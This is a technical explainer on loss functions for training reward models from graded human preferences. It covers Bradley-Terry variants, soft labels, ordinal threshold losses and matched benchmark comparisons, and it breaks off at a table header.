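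For a unanimous pair, weighting speeds up the widening of the gap but doesn't give it an end point. Disagreement does, and it is common: in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the sequel to Apple's first report, graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of the data. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators prefers A, each with weight $w_A$, and the rest prefer B with weight $w_B$. With $\Delta$ now standing for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

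$$-q\,w_A\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\,w_B\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

At the minimum the two pulls cancel, so $q\,w_A\,\sigma(-\Delta) = (1-q)\,w_B\,\sigma(\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, the best gap is

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

The first term is the plain Bradley-Terry gap, and the second shifts it toward the side with stronger preferences. If two annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, the plain gap is 0.69 in A's favor. The scaled gap is $\log\frac{2}{3}$, or −0.41, so B gets the higher score even though most annotators prefer A. A developer may well want stronger preferences to count for more, but $\sigma(\Delta)$ then no longer gives the share of people who prefer A.

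Weighting by preference strength can't reverse the majority preference within a single HelpSteer2-Preference pair, because Wang and colleagues merged the annotations into one label before training, but it can do so across pairs that the model treats alike. If long answers usually win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot, the weights can lead the model to score shorter answers higher.

When annotators on both sides feel equally strongly, the weights in the scaled loss cancel, so it gives the same best gap as the plain loss. A margin still changes the gap. If annotators split two to one in favor of A and all of them call their choice "much better", a margin of 3 raises the best gap to about 3.0, which makes the predicted share for A 95% instead of 67%. Soft labels of 0.95 give a gap of 0.62, slightly below that of the plain loss.

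### Constants without a model of grading

Developers have to guess all these margins, weights and probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. They also note that developers must retune the constants whenever the number or definition of the grades changes. The choice can have a large effect. For example, raising the top soft label from 0.95 to 0.99 increases its target gap from 2.94 to 4.60.

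Their deeper objection is that these losses aren't derived from any model of how people choose grades. The plain loss is derived from a model of how people choose between two responses, and its probabilities for the two choices add up to one. With margins, the corresponding "probabilities" no longer do. For example, with four strengths in each direction and Meta's larger margins, those for the eight possible labels add up to 1.87 when the responses have equal scores and 3.82 when the scores differ by 5.

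The numbers make more sense as the probability of a preference *at least* this strong. Under that interpretation, the margin loss sets no upper limit on the gap, so it never penalizes one that is far too large for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordinal loss that sets both upper and lower limits and learns them from the data.

### Grades as shares of people

The objection is less decisive against soft labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, start from the share of the population that would prefer the first response and treat each annotator's grade as an estimate of that share. Every grade becomes a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. Their only assumption about the grades is that, for any pair, these numbers average out to the true share:

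$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. If annotators can only choose 0 or 1, the grade is 1 in 80% of cases. If they can also choose "same", worth 0.5, they could choose 1 in 60% of cases and "same" in the other 40%, which also averages 0.8. The soft-label loss is linear in the grade $Z$, so its expected value depends only on this average, and with unlimited data both scales lead to the same reward model. But the finer grades are less noisy, with a variance of 0.06 instead of 0.16.

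Liu and colleagues prove a related result for finite datasets about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. If the coarser labels are equivalent to the finer ones with added randomness that leaves the average unchanged, then the complexity is no higher with the finer labels. By this measure, any scale that satisfies the assumption is at least as good as a two-way choice. The finer labels therefore give an equal or tighter bound on the difference between training and test loss, but they don't guarantee a better model.

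The assumption is the weak point, because it equates how strongly people prefer a response with how many people prefer it. Nearly everyone may find a response slightly better than the same response with a typo. The right label is then close to 1, but a developer who sets "slightly better" to 0.75 trains the model to predict that a quarter of people would choose the response with the typo. To fix this, Liu and colleagues would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines instead define the grades by the kind of difference, such as taste or correctness, so there is little reason to expect those grades to satisfy the assumption.

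In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the assumption held, finer labels improved accuracy, and most of the gain came from allowing "same" as a third grade. They took the population shares from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and sampled grades that average out to those shares exactly. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two grades to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 82.4% with two grades to 85.8% with three and did not improve further with five.

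A second experiment varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Ties have a label of 0.5, so they pull the gap between the two responses' scores toward zero. Making a quarter of the pairs ties left Llama's RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged and raised Gemma's from 83.2% to 84.9%. The cross-entropy against the large model's shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Ties seem most useful for keeping the gaps from growing too large. When all the pairs were ties, a model could minimize the loss by giving every response the same score, and accuracy fell below 50%.

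Developers often discard labels for the strength of a preference. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected labels with four strengths of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

### Trusting strength only within a group

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses preference strength without assigning it a number. It assumes only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference. A group might contain all the comparisons by one annotator, so that "much better" need not mean the same thing to different annotators. The signal can be the stated strength, the agreement between annotators, or the response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead uses an explicit model of how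 long decisions take.

ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial last item with a gap fixed at 0. It then applies the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the next item from those that remain, with probability proportional to $e$ to the power of the item's score. Here the items are comparisons and their scores are reward gaps. For two comparisons, with the stronger one first, the probability of the right ranking is

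$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}.$$

The second factor is $\sigma(\Delta_2)$, the Bradley-Terry probability. A group with a single comparison has only that factor, so a developer can mix data with and without strengths. The first factor favors a larger gap for the stronger preference. If the stronger preference has a gap of 2 and the weaker a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53 and the pull on the weaker comparison's gap is −0.55, so training narrows it. The developer doesn't need to set margins or weights but does have to choose the groups.

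Simulations support using groups. Kaufmann and colleagues generated response times from known differences in quality and gave each group its own speed, as if some annotators were slower than others. ResponseRank matched plain Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. When they pooled the groups into one, most of the advantage disappeared.

The results on real text are mixed. MultiPref, a preference dataset from 227 crowdworkers, has four annotations for each comparison. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, averaged over 30 runs. But this version didn't group comparisons by annotator or anything else, so the gain doesn't test the central idea. The baseline also used no strength information. A plain Bradley-Terry loss trained on all four votes would learn from their disagreement too, and the experiment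 doesn't show how much of the gain it would recover.

The version closest to graded labels ranked each annotator's comparisons by stated strength. It gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). MultiPref labels preferences only as slight or clear, and a ranking needs comparisons with different labels, so a finer scale might do better. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in categories and write justifications. In four simulated control tasks, ResponseRank generally improved the reward models and the resulting policies, but with five runs per setting the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

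### Turning ratings into pairs

A developer who has only ratings can still use these losses by subtracting one rating from the other and treating the difference as the strength of the preference. If the two ratings are equal, the pair drops out, because the plain loss has no winner to train on and the scaled loss gives the pair a weight of 0. In HelpSteer2 this would remove more than a quarter of the pairs. A soft label of 0.5 keeps tied pairs in the data, but it trains the model to score the two responses equally, even where direct comparisons showed a preference.

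The remaining rating differences only roughly indicate the strength of a preference. Among HelpSteer2-Preference pairs with a slight preference, 58.0% had helpfulness ratings one point apart. Subtracting ratings also reintroduces the assumption that grades are equally spaced.

Wang and colleagues tested the conversion by taking their helpfulness regression model, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and training it further with the scaled loss. Training on direct comparisons raised the score to 93.7, while training on converted ratings gave 92.9. This is a hard test for conversion because the starting model had already learned from the same ratings. They also trained policies on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, the policy's win rate was 38.1% before DPO, 40.4% after DPO on direct comparisons,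 and 32.6% after DPO on converted ratings.

Converting grades to pairs also discards their absolute level, so adding the same offset to all the scores for a prompt again leaves the loss unchanged. One remedy is to pair responses to different prompts, such as a response graded 4 on one prompt with a response graded 2 on another, because the offsets then no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues argue that such cross-prompt comparisons can make reward modeling more effective.

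Another remedy is to train on both kinds of label. Apple's annotators also graded each response separately for instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Apple added these grades to the pairwise loss as regularization terms and found that they improved the reward model's accuracy. Meta similarly added a term that trained the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Pair accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model identified at a fixed score cut-off rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

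## How do ordinal losses learn the boundaries between grades?

With an ordinal loss, the model learns the distances between grades from the same labels as the reward. Squared error treats the grades as equally spaced, and pairwise losses need margins or soft labels that a developer picks by hand. Peter McCullagh published the usual ordinal model in 1980, and *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) applies it to deep neural networks.

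### From a hidden score to a rating

The model assumes that an annotator forms an impression of a response, equal to its score $r$ plus a random error, and gives the grade whose interval contains that impression. As *Order Matters* explains, a scale with $J$ grades needs $J-1$ cut points. A 0-to-4 scale therefore has four thresholds, where $\theta_k$ is the point at which grade $k-1$ gives way to grade $k$. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of grade $k$ or higher is

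$$P(g \ge k) = \sigma(r - \theta_k),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a threshold in place of the other response's score. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of one exact grade:

$$P(g = k) = \sigma(r - \theta_k) - \sigma(r - \theta_{k+1})$$

For the bottom grade the first term is 1, and for the top grade the second term is 0. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's grade. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model.

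With thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 3, a response with a score of 1.5 has probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.26, 0.44 and 0.18 for grades 0 to 4. The loss is 0.82 if the annotator gives a 3 and 3.53 if the annotator gives a 0. The calculation uses only the order of the grades, so renumbering the top grade as 10 would not change the loss.

The optimizer adjusts the boundaries along with the reward model's parameters. A label of 3 pushes the two boundaries of its interval apart, because a wider interval makes a 3 more probable. Labels of 2 and 4 push them back together. If annotators give a 3 to responses of very different quality, the interval for 3 ends up wide.

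The pull on the score has a simple form. Differentiating the loss for grade $k$ gives

$$\text{pull} = 1 - \sigma(r - \theta_k) - \sigma(r - \theta_{k+1}),$$

which is zero when the score is exactly halfway between the two thresholds. A single label of 2 thus draws the score toward the middle of the interval for 2, here 0.25. The top and bottom grades have only one boundary each, so a 4 always pulls the score up and a 0 always pulls it down. No label pulls with a force greater than 1.

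Ratings also make scores comparable across prompts, because all prompts share the same thresholds. Adding 5 to every score and every threshold leaves the loss unchanged, but adding 5 only to the scores of answers about cooking changes it. A developer can therefore filter answers to different prompts with a single cut-off, which plain Bradley-Terry training doesn't allow.

The ordinal model makes assumptions about how annotators disagree. Raising the score by one point multiplies the odds of passing each threshold by about 2.7, which is why the model is also known as the proportional odds model. It also assumes that annotators' errors have the same spread for every response. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and half the annotators give a response a 0 while the other half give it a 4. The best-fitting score is 0, where the model predicts a 46% chance of a 2 and only 5% for each of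 the grades people gave. A classification head could reproduce the split exactly.

The ordered probit model replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. The two curves are similar in the middle, but the normal distribution has thinner tails, so an extreme label produces a larger loss. If a response scores six standard deviations of annotator error above the lowest threshold and an annotator labels it 0, the loss is about 11 under the logit and 21 under the probit. The probit's gradient also keeps growing with distance, so one careless label can move the score a long way.

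### The same model for graded comparisons

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered logit to comparisons by putting the reward gap $\Delta$ where the score was. A scale from −3 to +3 has seven grades, with 0 for "about equal", and so it needs six thresholds. Each grade's probability is

$$P(z) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta),$$

where $\theta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\theta_{\text{upper}}$ are the boundaries of that grade's interval.

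With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a reward gap of 1, the probabilities for grades −3 to +3 are about 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.20, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.12. The gap is in the middle of the interval for +1, yet +2 is slightly more probable because its interval is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues treat choosing the interval that contains the gap as equivalent to choosing the most probable grade, but in this example the first method predicts +1 and the second predicts +2.

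Plain Bradley-Terry is the special case with two grades and one boundary at zero. The loss for the strongest grade, $-\log\sigma(\Delta - \theta_3)$, is the same as Meta's margin loss with a margin of $\theta_3$, except that the data determine the margin. For "slightly better", the second boundary also sets an upper limit on the gap, which a margin loss doesn't do. If the gap for such a pair grows to 5, the pull is about −0.96, so training narrows the gap.

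The middle interval lets the model learn from near-ties, because a label of 0 draws the gap toward zero. Wang and colleagues dropped near-ties from HelpSteer2-Preference, but Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them. Their training and test sets total 9,125 pairs, almost exactly the number before the near-ties were dropped.

### One pair of boundaries or all of them

Another family of ordinal losses skips the probability model and penalizes a score for being on the wrong side of a threshold. In 2005, Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, compared two versions. The immediate-threshold loss uses only the boundaries of the labelled interval:

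$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \theta_{\text{lower}}) - \log\sigma(\theta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta)$$

The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for every threshold on the scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\theta_l \text{ below } z} -\log\sigma(\Delta - \theta_l) \;+ \sum_{\theta_l \text{ above } z} -\log\sigma(\theta_l - \Delta)$$

For a label of +1, the thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 belong in the first sum and those at 1.5 and 3 in the second. The index printed in Afsharrad and colleagues' paper places each positive grade one interval too low, so +1 has the same loss as 0. This contradicts the paper's own formula for the probabilities, so anyone who implements the loss should check the index.

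The table shows how each possible label would pull a reward gap that is now 1.

| Label | Interval for the gap | Ordered logit | Immediate-threshold | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −3 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −3.84 |
| −2 | −3 to −1.5 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −2.84 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −1.84 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.84 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
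| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| +3 | above 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.16 |

The ordered logit and immediate-threshold columns are identical, and they would be for any gap. A little algebra shows why. For an interval of width $w$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} - \log(1 - e^{-w}),$$

and the extra term doesn't contain the reward gap. With the thresholds held fixed, the two losses train the reward model in exactly the same way. They differ in how they place the thresholds: the extra term grows without limit as an interval shrinks to nothing, so the ordered logit keeps the boundaries of any grade in use apart. Afsharrad and colleagues left the immediate-threshold loss out of their experiments because it had done worse than the all-threshold loss for Rennie and Srebro.

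Each pull in the all-threshold column is the label minus the model's mean predicted grade, which is 0.84 at this gap. A label of −3 therefore pulls almost four times as hard as it does under the ordered logit, and the best score for given thresholds depends only on the average label. This partly restores the assumption that grades are equally spaced.

Suppose one response gets grades of 3, 3 and 3 and another gets 4, 4 and 1, with thresholds again at −2, −0.5, 1 and 3. Both average 3, and the all-threshold loss gives both a score of about 2.2. The ordered logit gives the first response a 2.0 and the second a 3.1, because the gradient from the single grade of 1 can't exceed 1 in magnitude. A developer who regards that grade as a mistake will prefer the ordered logit, but one who thinks the annotator spotted a real flaw may not.

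In the all-threshold loss, each threshold settles where the average predicted probability of a label above it equals the actual share of labels above it, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that threshold is zero there. If 12% of all labels are +3, the top threshold moves until the predicted probability of +3 averages 12% across all pairs.

Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) show in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* that, with unlimited data, the ordered logit and the all-threshold loss lead to the median grade, which has the smallest average distance from people's labels. The immediate-threshold loss leads to the most common grade. If 30% of people give a response a 1, 30% a 2 and 40% a 4, the median is 2 and the most common grade is 4. The median seems the better target for a reward meant to reflect general opinion, since the most common grade may not reflect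 how the other 60% voted.

The proof assumes that the distance to each threshold can vary freely from one response to the next. Under that assumption, the logistic all-threshold loss and the ordered logit have the same ideal solution. But a reward model has one score per response and one shared set of thresholds, so the two losses can have different solutions when the labels don't fit the model, as they did for the grades of 4, 4 and 1.

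Pedregosa and colleagues also show how to minimize other kinds of error by weighting the thresholds. For squared error, the nearest violated threshold gets a weight of 1, the next 3, then 5, and so on. This version beat ordinary least squares on seven of nine datasets.

Rennie and Srebro tested the losses on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The all-threshold loss had the lowest average error in grades, clearly lower than the immediate-threshold and classification losses. It also predicted the exact grade most often, but that lead was small enough that it could be due to chance (p < 0.14). Squared error was off by 1.33 grades on average, while the other losses were all off by less than 0.8. The gap is large enough that poor tuning of the squared-error baseline may explain part of it.

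### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when rewards and thresholds are learned together and every training pair's reward gap is already inside the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. For example, a pair labelled +1 with a reward gap of 1 and thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 has a loss of 1.41. Doubling everything lowers the loss to 0.77, and multiplying by ten lowers it to 0.01. The loss approaches zero as the numbers grow, so no finite set of rewards and thresholds minimizes it.

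Plain Bradley-Terry has the same weakness with unanimous pairs, and developers often contain it by training for a single pass. Contradictory labels help too, because a gap in the wrong interval costs more as the scale grows. But a large network that trains for eight passes, as in these experiments, can fit much of the contradiction away. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds:

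$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_l \theta_l^2$$

The penalty also fixes the scale of the reward, because once the thresholds can't grow, a widening gap between the chosen and rejected scores soon falls in the interval for the wrong grade. Without the penalty, the scores of chosen and rejected responses kept moving apart throughout training. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, the scores on held-out pairs settled at around 0 to 2 for chosen responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

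A developer who raises $\lambda$ to steady the thresholds may also shrink the rewards. In the formula for the optimal policy, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the weight that keeps the policy near its starting point, so smaller rewards hold the policy closer to that point. The penalty can be large even when $\lambda$ is small. For thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, the squares add up to 23, so $\lambda = 0.1$ adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with an average loss of about 1.7 for a pair with a gap of 1. If the developer averages the loss over a batch, the penalty will draw the thresholds closer together than the labels alone would.

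The penalty does nothing about the arbitrary offset for each prompt, since the loss for comparisons still uses only reward gaps.

The thresholds must stay in order, so Afsharrad and colleagues learn the distances between them and write each distance as an exponential, which is always positive. They also give the thresholds a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate for the language model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the outer thresholds stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. The reward model was unreliable during the jumps, so they excluded checkpoints from those periods. A developer who keeps the last checkpoint could end up with one from such a period.

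### Symmetric thresholds

In a comparison, calling the first response much better is the same judgment as calling the second much worse. If the order of presentation has no effect, swapping the responses should flip the sign of the gap and the sign of the grade and change nothing else. The probability of grade $k$ or higher at gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta - \theta_k)$, and the probability of grade $-k$ or lower at gap $-\Delta$ is $\sigma(\theta_{-k} + \Delta)$. These are equal for every gap only if

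$$\theta_{-k} = -\theta_k.$$

Afsharrad and colleagues prove this as their second theorem. It cuts the number of thresholds from six to three.

They suggest that loss aversion or a bias toward negative judgments could break the symmetry. That seems doubtful for comparisons, where every judgment against one response favors the other. A bias toward whichever response comes first would break it, and separate thresholds could account for that bias. In their benchmarks, the symmetric version of the ordered logit usually did better than the asymmetric one.

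### Ratings of robot behaviour

Researchers who train simulated robots have also developed ordinal losses. People watch short clips of behaviour, called trajectories, and rate each one. The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the loss uses the sum of those scores, called the return, in place of a response's score.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the returns to run from 0 to 1 and divide that range into one interval per grade. The predicted probability of a grade is high when the return $R$ is inside its interval, from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, and falls as the return moves away:

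$$Q_i \propto e^{-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})}$$

The constant $k$ reflects how consistent the ratings are. With five equal intervals and $k = 30$, a return of 0.5 gives the middle grade a probability of 0.62 and each neighbour 0.19. Training then minimizes cross-entropy. White and colleagues sort the predicted returns and place the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as people gave that grade, instead of learning the boundaries by gradient descent. The all-threshold loss similarly matches average predicted shares, but through training.

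In a study with 20 participants, policies trained on two-grade ratings did about as well as or better than policies trained on comparisons. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. When one researcher rated clips on scales with two to eight grades, scales with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method that uses no boundaries between grades. Each training step draws one clip from every grade, predicts the clips' returns and ranks them from 0 upward. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its grade. If three clips have grades of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, so the method uses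 "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the returns.

Kharyal and colleagues object that the older loss pulls every clip toward the middle of its grade's interval, even if some clips with the same grade are better than others. The ordered logit does the same when a response has a single label from the middle of the scale. It can still recover differences within a grade when annotators make errors, because a response near the top of the interval for 3 will sometimes get a 4. The proof by Kharyal and colleagues that the older loss can miss the true reward assumes error-free ratings, which don't provide this extra information.

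Under the same assumption, they prove that the ranking loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that put every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. Stretching the returns without changing their order leaves the loss the same, so training doesn't determine the size of the reward gaps. Policy training with a KL penalty depends on that size.

In tests with simulated ratings, the ranking loss achieved an average return of −19.9 on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm must touch a target, compared with −39.1 for the older loss. It also learned faster on two other tasks, though the two losses' final returns on those tasks didn't differ significantly over five runs. Kharyal and colleagues also tested the method with ratings collected during training, comparing it with the older loss and three preference-based methods on six tasks. They report that it achieved higher final returns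 than all four alternatives on four tasks and learned faster on three.

The statistical evidence from the six-task comparison is weaker than it looks. By the p-values in the paper's appendix, only one task meets the paper's own standard for faster learning than all four other methods. The p-values for final returns also look too small for five runs per method. On one walking task, the paper reports a p-value of 0.005 for returns of 737 ± 173 and 627 ± 199, but with five runs each the p-value would be about 0.4.

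The study with people is more persuasive. Eight participants rated clips for one or both of two tasks, on scales they chose themselves, which had 4 to 12 grades. With 100 ratings per person per task, the ranking loss reached an average return of −27.7 on Reacher, compared with −44.6 for the older loss. On Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward, the ranking loss averaged 1,410 and the older loss 724. Both differences were significant (p < 0.006).

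These reward models had a single hidden layer of 10 to 100 units, and none of these studies tested the method on language. With language, drawing one response from each grade would usually mean ranking answers to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts if a 3 means the same thing for every prompt. Rare grades could be a problem because each draw needs a clip from every grade. Some participants gave a particular grade to only one clip, so that clip would appear in every draw.

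## Which loss ranks responses most accurately when the data are matched?

No loss is reliably the most accurate. When researchers train reward models on the same responses with different losses, plain Bradley-Terry usually does worst. Losses that use the strength of a preference, or the ratings themselves, mostly score within a few points of one another. Their order changes with the benchmark and with the base model, which is the language model that the developer turns into a reward model.

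### What has to match

Published reward models usually differ in their training data as well as their loss, and the data can matter far more. Wang and colleagues point to results on Chat-Hard, RewardBench's category of good and great responses. Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters ranked at most 60% of the pairs in this category correctly after training on any of three older datasets, and more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2. A difference that large would hide a gain of a point or two from a better loss, so a fair test needs the same prompts and responses for every loss.

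A fair test of the losses also needs labels of the kind each loss is meant for. Ratings converted to pairs are a poor substitute for direct comparisons, so a study that used them to train models with pairwise losses would make those losses look less accurate than they are.

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference meet both conditions, but they don't give every loss the same amount of data. Regression can use both responses to every prompt, but the pairwise losses can use only two-thirds of the prompts, because Wang and colleagues dropped near-ties and contested pairs.

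### The first matched test

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues used these data to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with several losses. The table shows overall RewardBench scores, each the mean of four category scores.

| Loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
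| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

In the first column, regression beats the scaled loss by 0.3 points, which is too little to show that it is better. With 2,985 prompts and about 93% ranked correctly, the choice of benchmark prompts alone gives each score a standard error of about half a point. Training adds more variation. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and repeated their two-stage training, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. The overlap may have helped slightly, or the drop may just be normal variation between training runs.

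The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and plain losses is harder to dismiss, but it still comes from one comparison. Wang and colleagues also tested up to four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the best one. They did this for every loss, so it doesn't obviously favor any of them, but it makes small gaps even less trustworthy. For the five-attribute regression model, they also searched a grid of about four million attribute weightings, using RewardBench scores to choose, yet this model still finished behind the one trained on helpfulness alone.

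They conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The margin loss doesn't fit this explanation well, because it uses the strength of each preference and still only tied with the plain loss overall. Despite the tie, the margin loss did much better on Safety (94.6 against 90.5) and much worse on Reasoning (94.8 against 97.9). Plain Bradley-Terry had the highest Reasoning score of any model trained in a single stage, and it fell behind regression mainly on Chat-Hard (80.3 against 84.2) and Safety. The Reasoning score would matter more to a developer who mostly needs to tell correct code from incorrect code than to one building a general assistant.

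Wang and colleagues also trained models that read both responses together and name the better one, using cross-entropy on the words of the answer. These models scored 90.0 at best, and 88.1 when they first had to write a justification like the annotators'. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder because the model must in effect score two responses and then compare them.

### Regression first, comparisons second

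Training on ratings and then on comparisons gives the highest score in the table. Starting from the regression model raised the scores of all three pairwise losses by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the regression model is a better starting point for pairwise training because an untrained head has a high initial loss.

The two-stage model also learned from more labels than either single-stage model, which could explain the gain by itself. The test with converted ratings supports this explanation, because it used the same two stages without new labels and the score didn't improve. But new labels alone weren't enough, because only the scaled loss improved on the regression model's score of 93.0, by 0.7 points. The plain loss lowered the score to 92.7, and the margin loss left it unchanged.

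The order of the stages seems to matter. Regression training that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model reached 92.2, below regression alone. Bradley-Terry scores can take any value (here, roughly between −35 and 5), so a regression loss with targets from 0 to 4 starts with very large errors. Bringing the scores into that range may undo much of what the model learned in the first stage.

A final step raised the two-stage score by 0.4 points to 94.1, the top of the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. This gain is only weak evidence about the losses, because it came from extending the change in the model's parameters between the two stages by a factor of 1.52. Wang and colleagues found this factor by trying values from 1.1 to 2.0 and then searching more finely around the best one.

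### Forty smaller base models

The largest reported gap between regression and Bradley-Terry comes from a study of base models, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025). The study trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once with five-attribute regression on HelpSteer2 and once with plain Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40. Its average was 75.6, against 62.6 for Bradley-Terry.

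The missing pairs could explain the result, and Ahrabian and colleagues mention in a footnote that the comparison data exclude responses the annotators couldn't separate. But the training differed by more than the missing third of the pairs. Regression models went through their data twice and Bradley-Terry models once, so regression processed about three times as many responses. With batches of 64 pairs, a Bradley-Terry model got only about 106 updates, the first 20 of them as a warm-up.

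But Wang and colleagues had the same imbalance, with two passes for regression and one for Bradley-Terry, and their gap was at most 1.5 points. Less data may hurt a small model more than a large one, but the imbalance can't fully explain the larger gap.

In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, the gap averages 16.3 points for the 21 models with at least 6 billion parameters and 9.5 points for the 19 smaller ones. These results mostly conflict with their proposal that stronger base models narrow the gap, though the proposal would explain why the gap nearly vanished at 70 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B, one of their two examples of a strong model with a small gap, has a gap of 15.8 points, which is above the overall average.

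A likelier explanation is that many of the Bradley-Terry runs failed. RewardBench's Chat category is easy, and even the worst regression model scored 84.6% on it. Falcon3-7B scored 96.6% with regression but 50.6% with Bradley-Terry, which is about chance. A loss that only used its labels less well would not lower accuracy that far. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

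Afsharrad and colleagues provide a direct check because they used one of the same base models as Ahrabian and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from the Tulu 3 project. Ahrabian and colleagues got 62.1 from it with plain Bradley-Terry. On the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Afsharrad and colleagues got 80.2 with a margin, 75.7 with the scaled loss and 72.2 with soft labels. Their main tables omit plain Bradley-Terry, but in a separate analysis it made 433 errors on RewardBench, ranking about 85% of the pairs correctly. Unlike the overall score, that figure counts every pair equally, but that difference in weighting can hardly account for a gap of more than 20 points.

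The 13-point average gap therefore suggests that regression is easier to train, but it is poor evidence about how well the two losses can rank responses. One simple regression recipe worked for nearly every base model of reasonable size, which may matter more to a developer with little time for tuning than the best achievable score.

### Learned thresholds against fixed constants

Afsharrad and colleagues compared six pairwise losses in March 2026. Three (margin, scaled and soft-label) use constants that a developer sets. The other three learn their thresholds: the ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, the ordered logit with separate thresholds for each direction, and the all-threshold loss. They used each loss to train reward models from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. They chose checkpoints by pair accuracy on validation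 data, not by benchmark results.

They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which measures how well a reward model detects subtle errors and how little style affects its scores. RM-Bench's hardest comparisons pair a plainly written good answer with a bad one that is more elaborately presented. The next table shows the overall scores averaged across the six combinations of base model and dataset. The last column shows how often each loss came first in the twelve comparisons, six on each benchmark.

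| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | First places |
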